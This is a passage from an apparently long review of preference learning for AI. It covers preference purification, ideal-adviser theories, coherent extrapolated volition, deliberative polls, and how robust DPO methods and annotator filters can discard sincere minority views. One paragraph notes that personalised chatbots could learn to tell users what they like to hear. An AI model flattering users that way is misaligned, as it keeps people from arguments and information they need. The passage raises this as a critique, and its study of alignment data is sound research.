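The drawback of this caution is that a single contrary choice leaves a pair unranked. Ruth's misclick on A would remove her ranking of B above A. To restore it, a developer has to decide that the misclick doesn't count.

### Which choices don't count

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because of inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast. They call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses when they understand the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they prefer being hit by a car.

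Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* accepts a similar case. Norma has heard that a yellow box contains pears and a red one apples. She misremembers, and takes the yellow box because she expects bananas. If she would have taken the red box after looking inside both, it seems fair to say that the red box is better for her.

Sugden is less happy with an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim helped to run. People valued the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its interest rate. When someone gave two different values and didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that both descriptions are equally accurate. An untrained person may have no settled view of how much to discount future money, in which case neither value is a miscalculation of what they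 really want.

Elena's case is harder still, since she understands both answers whichever prompt she sees. Two developers could each claim to be correcting a failure of attention and reach opposite rankings. One might exclude the choices she made with the neutral prompt, arguing that it let her overlook people who feel like a burden, which would put B above A. The other might exclude the choices she made with the other prompt, arguing that it made her pay too much attention to those people, which would put A above B.

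Asking Elena which of her choices should count wouldn't settle the matter, because her answer would be another choice, made in response to a question with its own wording. If it conflicted with an earlier choice, the developer would need a reason to give it priority. Bernheim and Rangel point out that appealing to another choice about choices could go on forever.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

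*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes a more basic objection. It argues that purification treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that psychology provides no evidence of such a chooser. In one experiment, students who owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12. Psychologists can explain the gap by the greater weight people give to losses than to gains, but this explanation doesn't imply that either price reflects a true preference.

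"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. It then describes SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but with unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but there may be no calculation that shows how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasons don't favour either food, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front because he feels inclined to. Joe's choices could therefore depend on the display just as much after every failure of reasoning had been removed.

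Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, denies that purification needs an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that eating fruit rather than cake would serve what matters most to him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe's regrets may also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

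The critics can make this reply because their Joe values both health and small pleasures. Hausman's argument is much stronger for a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke, no matter when or where he is asked. Whether purification can find a preference probably varies by person and by question, depending on how far the person's other attitudes agree.

A defender could also drop the claim that the purified preference already exists in the person. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, counts a preference as someone's own if ideal reasoning would lead to it from what currently matters to them. Sugden replies that what matters to people may change with the situation.

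Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, identifies another gap in the argument for purification. Even if rationality requires people to have consistent preferences, there may be several consistent sets they could adopt, with nothing to determine which is theirs. The statistician Leonard Savage once found that his own preferences were inconsistent. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage's own theory of rational choice ruled out this combination. He reversed the second preference and said he had corrected an error, but reversing the first would have satisfied the theory just as well.

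When a person's attitudes leave such a choice open, an analyst who wants a single answer has to choose for them. Thoma suspects that analysts tend to choose in line with their own values. Advocates of nudging usually assume that people really prefer the healthier food, and some methods for correcting attitudes to risk rest on the assumption that people shouldn't be averse to risk in itself. Thoma prefers Bernheim and Rangel's rule because it can leave some pairs of options unranked.

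Sugden proposes that we stop looking for true preferences and instead judge institutions by the opportunities they give people. A 30-year-old can reasonably want a larger pension without knowing how they will want to spend it at 70. Similarly, it can be in Joe's interest to have both cake and fruit available, whether or not his choices between them are consistent. An assistant designed on this principle might offer users both assisted-dying answers, but it would still have to put one first. Some people also want fewer options because they don't trust themselves, and Sugden admits he has said relatively little about this problem. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient.

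### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers have tried to define what is right or good in terms of what an idealised person would want. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly, has no personal interests or passions that bear on the case, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt objected that two observers who fit this description might still react differently.

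Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for one person. In his 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for him. The informed Lonnie is an adviser, not a model to copy, because someone who already knew everything would not want to look anything up but might well want their ignorant counterpart to do so.

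Other versions differ about what happens if idealised people disagree. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want us to do it in our circumstances. If they wouldn't agree about assisted dying, we would have no such reason for or against it. David Lewis defined a value in 1989 as something we would want to want if we imagined it as fully as possible, and he accepted that "we" might have to mean a limited group of similar people. On his view, A could be the correct label for one group and B for another.

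The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our attitudes make things valuable should idealise those attitudes. We trust an informed person's estimate of the time because there is an independent fact for them to get right. A realist can say the same about value, but people who think value depends on our attitudes mostly can't. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. A natural answer to Enoch is that information lets this person respond to pineapple as it is, rather than to a wrong idea of it.

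That answer works well for pineapple, because someone can taste it and remain much the same person. It is harder to extend to whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because some experiences exclude others. To know what it is like to live as an Amish person who has never known another way of life, an adviser would have to be ignorant of the other lives on offer, and then couldn't compare them. The adviser might live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but would eventually have to remember them all at once, and the memories might not preserve what each life was like.

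Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person who could appreciate every possible life might have a very different character from the one who needs advice. Suppose Nadia's adviser remembers dying in severe pain, dying peacefully, and dying while her children worried aloud about money. Those memories might leave the adviser terrified of pain, or so used to death that she no longer minds it. Nadia could reasonably ask why the preference of someone so different from her should count as hers.

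These objections are weaker against more modest corrections. A developer can tell Nadia what the studies found about pressure on patients without turning her into someone else. Thoma notes that economists who correct only people's failures to pursue their own ends avoid some of the problems with full information. But a developer who provides only some of the information has to choose which facts to include, and whether Nadia reads a patient's story or a table of statistics.

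### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed using idealised preferences to guide a superintelligent machine. He begins with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B.

Yudkowsky then extended the idea to everyone. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted to prevent the programmers from imposing their own moral views on everyone else.

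Agreement in this sense depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorise one. If extrapolation left humanity divided as the hundred annotators were after the studies, with 82% for answer A and 18% for answer B, and the minority still felt strongly, the machine would have no shared wish to act on. If people's extrapolated wishes opposed the whole procedure, it was supposed to shut itself down in an orderly way or replace itself with something else.

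The proposal therefore doesn't guarantee a correct label for every comparison, and it would be most likely to provide none for contested value questions. It also has a version of the regress that troubled Bernheim and Rangel. Different ways of extrapolating people, such as giving them facts first or making them kinder first, could lead to different results. Yudkowsky answered that the machine should extrapolate people as they would wish, but it would need some initial method to find out what they would wish.

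### Does reflection bring people closer together?

Researchers can't observe fully informed people, but they have observed people who are somewhat better informed. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups with a moderator, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. In 2019 James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues held one with 526 American voters over a long weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. The researchers reported large shifts toward the other party's positions on many of the most divisive proposals, and a control group showed no comparable change.

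This seems to be an unusually strong case. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls, and found only a slight tendency for opinions within a group to become more alike. People often changed their minds, but this didn't usually bring their group much closer to agreement.

Who takes part also matters. In 2005 David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged discussions among 63 people in two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. After people talked with others from their own city about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Each group could have taken its growing agreement as a sign that it was getting closer to the right answer.

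AI systems can help people find statements they agree on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system revised it. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher on average after the discussions. This change is real but modest, and part of it may depend on the mediator, since the system is designed to find wording that most members will endorse, and people on opposite sides can endorse the same statement without changing their view of the question.

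Two groups considered assisted dying with far more time and information than any annotator has, and roughly a quarter of their members still disagreed with the majority. In France, 184 randomly selected residents met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023 to consider end-of-life care. About 76% of those who voted at the end favoured some form of active assistance in dying. In England, a jury of 28 people spent eight weeks on the same subject in 2024. Twenty supported a change in the law, seven opposed it and one was undecided.

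A few weeks may be too short, so people who have spent years on moral questions are a useful comparison. In a 2012 experiment with 324 professional philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected both the philosophers' judgments and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. Some of them seem to have judged a case partly because of its position in the list, and then adopted a principle that fitted the judgment. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less sensitive than other academics to the order and wording of dilemmas. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce either effect.

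Reflection can therefore make a person's views more consistent without making them independent of where the person started. Two philosophers who saw the same dilemmas in different orders might each reach a consistent set of principles that conflicts with the other's. These experiments used artificial cases and brief reflection, so they don't show that a lifetime of argument would end the same way, but they give us a reason not to assume that it would end in agreement.

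### Deciding which influences to remove

Some corrections require hardly any moral judgment. Ruth knows which answer she meant to click on, and Norma knows which fruit she expected to find. Each would call her choice a mistake as soon as someone pointed it out, and so would everyone else. Sugden argues that advice to correct people's errors should cover only what those people themselves accept were errors.

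Contested value questions rarely pass this test. Suppose Daniel chose answer B partly because his grandmother spent her last year apologising for being a burden. Firth's ideal observer has no passions about the case, so a developer following Firth would try to discount Daniel's grief, and he might then choose A. Lewis's account calls for the fullest possible imagination, so a developer following Lewis would want Nadia to picture that year as vividly as Daniel remembers it, and she might then choose B. Neither Daniel nor Nadia has made a factual error about the law or the studies.

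Daniel might say that his grandmother taught him something the studies leave out, and Nadia might say that one painful memory has made him exaggerate a rare problem. To decide between them, the developer has to judge how much it matters that a dying person feels like a burden, which is a large part of what Daniel and Nadia disagree about. The developer makes similar judgments when deciding how much information is enough, whether a patient's story counts as evidence or as pressure, and what to do if an annotator's corrected views still support both answers. If the developer settles these questions by choosing the corrections that lead to the better answer, they have already assumed which answer is better, so the procedure can't show it.

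## Whose views do robust methods treat as correct?

A robust method needs a standard for judging which labels are wrong. The standard may be the majority's verdict, the predictions of the model in training, or the opinions of the researchers who wrote a screening test. The method then reduces the influence of labels that conflict with that standard. Critics object that this turns one group's views into ground truth and treats sincere disagreement as error. The strength of the objection depends on which standard is used and on what would happen if the developer left the labels alone.

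### Unusual tastes treated as errors

The clearest example comes from image generation. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced Adaptive-DPO, a version of DPO for text-to-image models. They attribute minority labels either to errors, such as choosing the plainly worse of two pictures of the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, or to "valid but niche preferences" that come from culture or personal taste. The researchers asked 25 people to compare two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left picture and seven preferred the right, which the dataset recorded as the winner.

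Adaptive-DPO then reduces the weight of both kinds of label in the same way. It compares several snapshots of the model from different stages of training. For each snapshot it calculates ℓ, a measure of how much more the snapshot favours the recorded winner than the original model did. Two numbers follow from this:

- c is high when the snapshots, on average, favour the picture that the annotator rejected.
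- s is the variance of ℓ across the snapshots, so it is high when the model keeps changing its verdict.

The weight of the label is

1 / (1 + k · s · c),

where k was 10 in one of the main experiments. If s is 0.5, a label with a c of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.67 and a label with a c of 0.9 gets 0.18. A second change to the loss makes training push harder on labels with low scores. The paper calls the two numbers "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses any information about annotators. A misclick and a sincere taste for an unusual style get the same weight if the snapshots respond to them in the same way.

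The method is milder than RE-PO in one respect, because it never treats a label as evidence for the opposite preference. A label that every snapshot contradicts with equal confidence even keeps its full weight, because the formula multiplies s by c.

Zhang and colleagues simulated minority labels by reversing labels at random. With 20% reversed, ordinary DPO's score on an automated quality measure fell from 0.16 to 0, while Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34. Adaptive-DPO also did better on the original labels, scoring 0.43 against 0.16. But random reversals resemble misclicks and don't reflect a shared taste, and the researchers acknowledge that real minority labels are different. The automated scores also mostly predict what people in general like, so they can't show how well the model serves people with unusual tastes.

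A company may reasonably want its default pictures to please most people. The paper's description of the method as "preserving legitimate majority preferences" is harder to accept, because the paper had just described some minority preferences as valid. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that noise in text data is mostly error, because the criteria there, such as length or accuracy, are simpler. But length is one of the most common reasons annotators sincerely disagree about text.

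### Near-certain labels for disputed conversations

The Dawid–Skene method, which inspired RE-PO, assumes that every item has one true label and estimates how often each rater misreports it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied the method to DICES, two collections of AI conversations that large panels had rated for safety. The first has 990 conversations with 58 to 75 raters each, and the second has 350 with 104 to 123. The method assigned one label a probability above 99% for 92% of conversations in the first collection and 98% in the second.

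The method reached this certainty by treating disagreement as error. It estimated that raters recognised unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and concentrated its estimates on "unsafe", the more common verdict.

Even with these error rates, a vote for "safe" can count for more than a vote for "unsafe". Suppose every rater recognises unsafe conversations 80% of the time and safe ones 55% of the time. A vote for "safe" then multiplies the odds that the conversation is safe by 0.55/0.20, or 2.75, while a vote for "unsafe" multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.80/0.45, or 1.78. If both labels were equally likely beforehand and 49 of 70 raters said "unsafe", the method would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the conversation was unsafe.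 If 42 of the 70 (60%) said "unsafe", it would give odds of about 64 to 1 that the conversation was *safe*.

The method's label doesn't always match the majority's, but its confidence is nearly always high because it treats 70 opinions as 70 independent readings of one fact. That is appropriate if the raters are all trying to detect the same thing. If some have a stricter idea of safety, adding raters increases the method's confidence without providing evidence about whose idea is right.

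Kohli also measured how far the results departed from the full panel's split between "safe" and "unsafe". With ten raters per conversation in the smaller collection, the Dawid–Skene labels were about seven times as far from that split as a simple count of the ten votes. But Kohli points out that someone who believes in a single true label would expect this difference, and that it does not make the raw counts correct. Caution is also warranted because 19 of the 123 raters in the smaller collection had failed quality checks, and the panel's split seems to include their votes.

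### How cleaning labels changes the winner

Even if every label is sincere, a developer has to combine the labels, and cleaning them can change the rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary training, which fits a Bradley–Terry model, ranks answers by their average chance of winning against the others. This ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. The result holds because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its wins in the data, and answers with higher scores have more predicted wins. The proof assumes that annotators compare every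 pair equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

Suppose annotators rank three answers about assisted dying. A emphasises autonomy, B emphasises protection, and C is a rambling version of B. Sixty percent of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A, because they prefer even a rambling case for protection to the case for autonomy.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
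|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other answers head to head, but B has the highest average win rate, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The best-fitting scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. If β is 0.1 and the original model is equally likely to give any of the three answers, DPO would make B about 21 times as likely as A.

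Now suppose the developer regards minority labels as mistakes and replaces every label with the majority's label for that pair. A then wins all its comparisons and comes first. Nobody has changed their mind, but the model now produces arguments for autonomy instead of protection.

Some robust methods keep the same winner. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 0.1 would raise the averages to 62.5% for A and 75% for B, leaving B first. A single flip rate adjusts every average by the same formula, so it widens the gaps between answers but keeps their order. But the loss that Nishimori and colleagues used to avoid estimating the flip rate would put A first, because it follows the majority on each pair.

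Neither winner is obviously the right one. A is most people's first choice and beats every rival, but 40% of people rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. B's lead depends on C being the third answer, which weakens the case for B. If the third answer had been a rambling version of A, A would have averaged 80% and B only 40%. The result of ordinary training can therefore depend on which bad answers are in the dataset.

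### Choosing annotators and checking their work

A developer can also favour one set of views before training begins. When OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, it had applicants rank answers that its researchers had also ranked, and looked for roughly 75% agreement. This is a sensible way to find people who read carefully, but it can also exclude people for their values if the test includes contested questions. Suppose a test has 14 factual comparisons and six on contested value questions. Daniel, who holds that the law should not risk even a few wrongful deaths, gets every factual comparison right and disagrees with the researchers on the other six. He scores 70% and fails, while someone who shares the researchers' values can get five factual comparisons wrong and still pass.

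Other developers remove unreliable annotators afterwards, often by looking for people who rarely agree with the rest. On the assisted-dying comparison with a 70/30 split, a supporter of A agrees with about 70% of the other annotators, someone who clicks at random agrees with half of them, and Daniel agrees with about 30%. A filter based only on such comparisons would remove Daniel before the random clicker. Most datasets also contain many comparisons on which people agree, and these would raise Daniel's agreement rate. If everyone except the clicker agreed on the rest, Daniel's rate would fall below the clicker's only when more than about 70% of the dataset was this divisive.

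In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three common filters on the smaller DICES collection and on a survey of 207 online workers about their working lives. Earlier quality checks had identified 15% of the raters and 19% of the workers as spammers. On the survey, no filter separated spammers from genuine participants more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES, two filters were more accurate than keeping everyone, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, they moved the average answer away from that of the genuine participants, often because they removed people who disagreed.

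The filters work best against people who answer at random, but few real spammers did this. Most gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. A spammer who always picks the most popular answer will often agree with other people and may pass the filter.

Fleisig and colleagues also recommend using other evidence, such as how long people take and how well they answer test questions with known answers. A test question can avoid the problem with Daniel's screening test if people on all sides accept its answer, such as a question about which text gives the right date. If the developer includes a contested question and supplies the "known" answer, the test again selects people by their values.

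### Noise detectors and benchmarks

Software can also look for suspicious labels without knowing who gave them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a detector called Cleanlab to five datasets. Cleanlab flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of labels in three of them, 39% in Anthropic's dialogue data and 48% in SHP, a collection of Reddit replies.

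The two high figures are probably poor estimates of how often annotators made mistakes. The paper treats each answer as a separate item with its own label, so a decent answer that lost to a better one may look mislabelled. A detector that couldn't predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them, which is close to the figure for SHP. Anthropic's data also combine comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, so a helpful reply to a dangerous request could correctly win in the first kind and lose in the second.

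Pan and colleagues propose a method that compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts and leaves out the labels that fit worst. They use the detector's estimate to decide how many to leave out. A developer who trusted that estimate on SHP would discard nearly half of the labels, starting with those that contradict the local consensus. If most labels on similar prompts about assisted dying favoured autonomy, the method would discard the labels favouring protection first.

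They tested the method only on the three datasets with few flagged labels, and they treated the original labels in those datasets as ground truth. They reversed some of the training labels, left the test labels unchanged and called the test sets "reliable oracles". The labels in one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, so a method scores well on it by recovering GPT-4's opinions.

Many noise tests work this way. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) give less weight to comparisons on which a small change to the model would sharply weaken its preference. They stress that this does not classify comparisons as good or bad. But in one of their main tests, they reversed labels in Anthropic's data and measured how well the model predicted the dataset's own test labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also call a model trained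 on unaltered labels the "clean baseline".

Such tests fairly measure recovery from damage the researchers caused themselves, but they show little about what happens to sincere minorities. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a model that gives the majority's answer a 51% chance of winning is as accurate as one that gives it 99%, and a method could erase the minority's views without becoming less accurate.

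### The political and cultural leanings of reward models

Research suggests that reward models favour some people's views over others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined which opinions they favour on controversial topics. The models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to adopt a particular group's preferences was not enough to solve the problem.

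Older evidence also shows a political lean. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues had reward models score pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Publicly available models trained on ordinary preference data gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. So did models trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. The lean was strongest on topics such as climate and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Since models trained only on factual labels also leaned left, annotators' political opinions can't be the whole explanation.

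These studies examined ordinary reward models, so robust methods can't explain their findings. But a method such as RE-PO, which discounts labels to which the model assigns low probability, could strengthen an existing lean. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare models trained on the same contested comparisons with and without the robust method.

### The case for correcting labels

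Training on the labels as they are also favours some people's views. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig and colleagues point out that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a popular site for labelling work, are younger and more often white than the general population. Projects often set no limit on how much one person can label, so a dataset may mostly record the opinions of its busiest annotators. Giving every label equal weight in training gives those annotators the most influence.

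Unaltered labels can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, US government aid for students from poorer families. Ordinary training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some students may never learn how they could afford college.

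Some minority labels are mistakes, but removing bad labels can also help a sincere minority. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators chose A, and 15 of those 70 are spammers who always click on the first answer. Without the spammers, support for A falls from 70% to about 65%. A developer who kept every annotator out of respect for diverse opinions would overstate support for the majority view.

People may also give false labels deliberately, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can gain influence under the Borda count by doing so. In the example with three answers, A's supporters could claim to prefer the rambling answer C to B. The averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. A method that treats the majority's labels as correct would not catch the liars, because they are the majority. Test questions might catch them, since almost nobody sincerely prefers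 the rambling version of an argument to the clear one.

A company can also openly discard labels that conflict with its own policy. The objection to robust methods applies when the developer presents the result as what people really prefer, or as the correct answer, and the only evidence against the discarded labels is that someone disagreed with them.

### Auditing a robust method

The charge holds most clearly when the same annotators keep dissenting because of their values and the method cannot independently tell dissent from carelessness. The correction also has to be strong enough to change the model's output. A dataset of arithmetic questions would contain little sincere dissent to lose. Yang and colleagues' defence against attackers is also largely exempt, because it limits the influence of votes on both sides equally.

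A developer can check for the problem by keeping the original labels, with a code for each annotator, and recording which labels the method discounted. The most direct test is to show the same people a sample of the comparisons whose labels were discounted. Suppose the developer retests 200 discounted labels on contested questions, and people with settled views misclick 5% of the time. About 190 people would choose the other answer the second time if all the original labels were slips, while about 190 would repeat their first choice if all were sincere. The developer should also retest some labels that the method did not discount, because people may be just as inconsistent about those.

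A repeated choice could still come from a misunderstanding, so the developer should also check how the same annotators do on factual comparisons. If the method rates Daniel as unreliable but he gets the dates and sums right, carelessness probably doesn't explain his votes on assisted dying. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that does part of this check by allowing different groups of annotators to have different true labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their actual competence, and were about equally good for majority and minority groups. But the model can perform poorly when few members of a minority have judged an item, and it can only protect groups that the developer has thought to distinguish.

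Finally, the developer can train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, then compare their answers to contested prompts. The developer should compare how often each model takes each side as well as which side it favours, because a method can leave the more common answer unchanged and still nearly eliminate the other. If the answers shift toward one side and most of the discounted labels are choices that people repeat, the method has been removing a point of view.

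## What can be learned without assuming one correct label?

If an audit shows that a robust method is removing a point of view, the developer could stop looking for one correct label per comparison. The labels still record what people chose, and a model can learn to predict those choices. But a chatbot has to give some answer when a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, so the developer also needs a rule for turning many people's choices into one output.

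### Predicting the spread of opinion

The simplest alternative is to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer. Ordinary training on all hundred assisted-dying labels already rewards this, because the penalty is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance, matching the share of annotators who chose it. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the predicted share for A rises toward 100%.

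A predicted split in opinion doesn't determine what the chatbot should write. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three possibilities. A model can present every reasonable view in one answer, adopt whichever view the user asks for, or vary its answers in proportion to opinion in some population. The third would suit a company that wants to simulate a survey, but it would be odd to choose at random which users get the case for autonomy and which get the case for protection. It would also be wrong for factual questions. If 30% of annotators believe that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, a model that matches their opinions will name him in 30% of its answers. The developer still has to decide which comparisons are factual and whose opinions to predict.

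Measuring a split also takes more labels. The standard error of a 70% share is 26 percentage points with three annotators per comparison, 14 with ten, and 5 with a hundred. At 50 cents a label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, a hundred labels would cost $50 per comparison. A model can partly make up for sparse labels by generalising from similar cases.

Keeping disagreement in the data may also improve a model on more conventional measures. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models on each version with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity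 of the models' output.

| How the training data handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Took the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping everything, even though it leaves only one label per answer. An average still reflects an objection from one rater in three, which a majority vote discards. Averaging also cancels out random errors, so someone who believed in a single correct rating would expect it to help too. The amount of data may matter as well. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so only about one answer in seven would have qualified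 for the full-agreement dataset, and the main text doesn't describe any step to make the five datasets the same size. The study also measured success using one AI judge's toxicity ratings. It is good evidence that majority voting can waste information, but it doesn't show that the resulting models represent a range of views.

### Modelling individuals and groups

A model can also predict what each annotator would choose. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which the developer picks a jury, perhaps twelve people, four of them disabled, and the model predicts how such a jury would decide. The juries that practitioners composed to judge toxic comments changed 14% of the classifications. The developer no longer has to know who is right, but has to decide who sits on the jury. Predictions for disabled jurors will be poor if few disabled people labelled the data.

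If the only juror is the user, the result is a personalised chatbot. Nadia would get the case for autonomy and Daniel the case for protection, and both would probably rate their answers highly. Preference data already favour answers that agree with the user, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, and personalisation would make it easier to predict what each user likes to hear. Personalisation does little harm when people differ over the length of an answer, but on assisted dying it could keep Daniel and Nadia from seeing the arguments most likely to change their minds. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single shared model may be better where a common notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

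Grouping people takes less data than modelling each of them, but someone has to choose the groups. When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from women and from men, the models differed in toxicity by only 0.035. People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Raters' agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) distinguishes belonging to a marginalised group from having the knowledge associated with its experience. A disabled annotator who has never thought about assisted dying may have less to add than a hospice nurse who isn't disabled.

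Researchers often group annotators by country. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to build reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They started with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data, then dropped most of the comparisons on which it agreed with a country's annotators, since those contain little that is distinctive. In the simplest version, each remaining comparison is weighted by the odds the global model gives the annotator's choice. If the model gives a Chilean annotator's choice a 40% chance, the weight is 0.67, and if it gives a 10% chance, the weight is 0.11.

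Oh and colleagues explain that strong disagreement with the global model is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. They don't assume that the global model is correct, but their method has a similar effect to RE-PO, which discounts labels to which the model assigns a low probability. With an older reward model, average accuracy in predicting each country's preferences rose from 58.6% to 62.1% after ordinary training on that country's data, and to 63.4% with their method. With a newer one, accuracy was 62.6% before training on the country's data, 62.9% after ordinary training and 61.8% with their method, though weighting without dropping any comparisons reached 63.0%. On comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with the older global model, the best country models still agreed with the global model 71% of the time. Oh and colleagues warn that countries contain minorities of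 their own and that all the data were in English. Some countries may also have had only a few dozen participants, since the cut-off was 20.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer with separate scores for each group could choose the answer whose lowest group score is highest. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues trained models this way and reported that it raised the win rate for minority groups by over 33% without worsening results for the majority.

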